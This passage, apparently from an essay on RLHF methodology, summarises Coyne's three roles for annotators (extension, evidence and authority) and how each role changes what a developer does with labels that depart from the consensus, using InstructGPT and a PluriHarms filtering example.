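If a departure from the consensus remains after these checks, what a developer should do with it depends on why they consulted annotators. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators, which he calls extension, evidence and authority.

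Under extension, annotators apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained with human feedback. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and one of their screening criteria was whether an applicant agreed with them at least 75% of the time. In this role, an annotator's departure from the designers' judgment is an error, so the developer can average it out, overrule it, or use a method that gives less weight to unreliable judges. If many annotators depart in the same direction, the instructions are probably unclear.

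When annotators provide evidence, they know something that the designers don't, so a label that departs from the consensus deserves investigation. On a question of fact, a lone dissenter may be the only expert, and it makes sense to select annotators for their knowledge. Averaging works if the annotators are usually right and make their mistakes independently, but shared errors violate that independence. Annotators can also be evidence of what a community thinks. In that case, Coyne recommends a representative panel and using the share of votes instead of the majority's choice, because the developer wants to measure the spread of opinion. He also advises against using agreement between annotators as a test of quality, since a divided community should produce divided labels.

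When annotators have authority, they help decide how the system should behave. Their answers count because of who they are, and Coyne thinks they can have this authority only as a group that represents the population, and only if the developer consents. The developer then has to respect an annotator's departure from the consensus even when it seems mistaken. A majority vote may still be a fair way to settle the matter, but the developer can't remove annotators for disagreeing with the designers or with each other.

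The objection that preferences are unstable may matter less when a label is treated as a vote than when it is treated as evidence of what someone wants. An answer made up on the spot is weak evidence, but it may still count as a vote, since elections don't exclude people who decide at the last minute or would vote differently next week. The filter that changed 18.6% of the verdicts in PluriHarms might therefore be a reasonable way to improve evidence but unfair if the labels are votes.

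Coyne argues that developers often mix these roles without noticing. For instance, it would be self-defeating to recruit a representative panel and then drop the members who disagree with the designers. Vague instructions can also mislead. InstructGPT's annotators had to check that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and they could have applied the company's standard, their community's or their own. If annotators choose different standards, the data will contain stable departures from the consensus that come from the instructions, not from anyone's preferences.

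He recommends dividing the judgment into parts and choosing a role for each. A reply to a grieving user might give a helpline number, follow a company rule about medical advice, and mention faith. If one annotator disagrees with the others on all three, the developer should look up the number, apply the company's rule, and count the annotator's opinion about faith alongside everyone else's.
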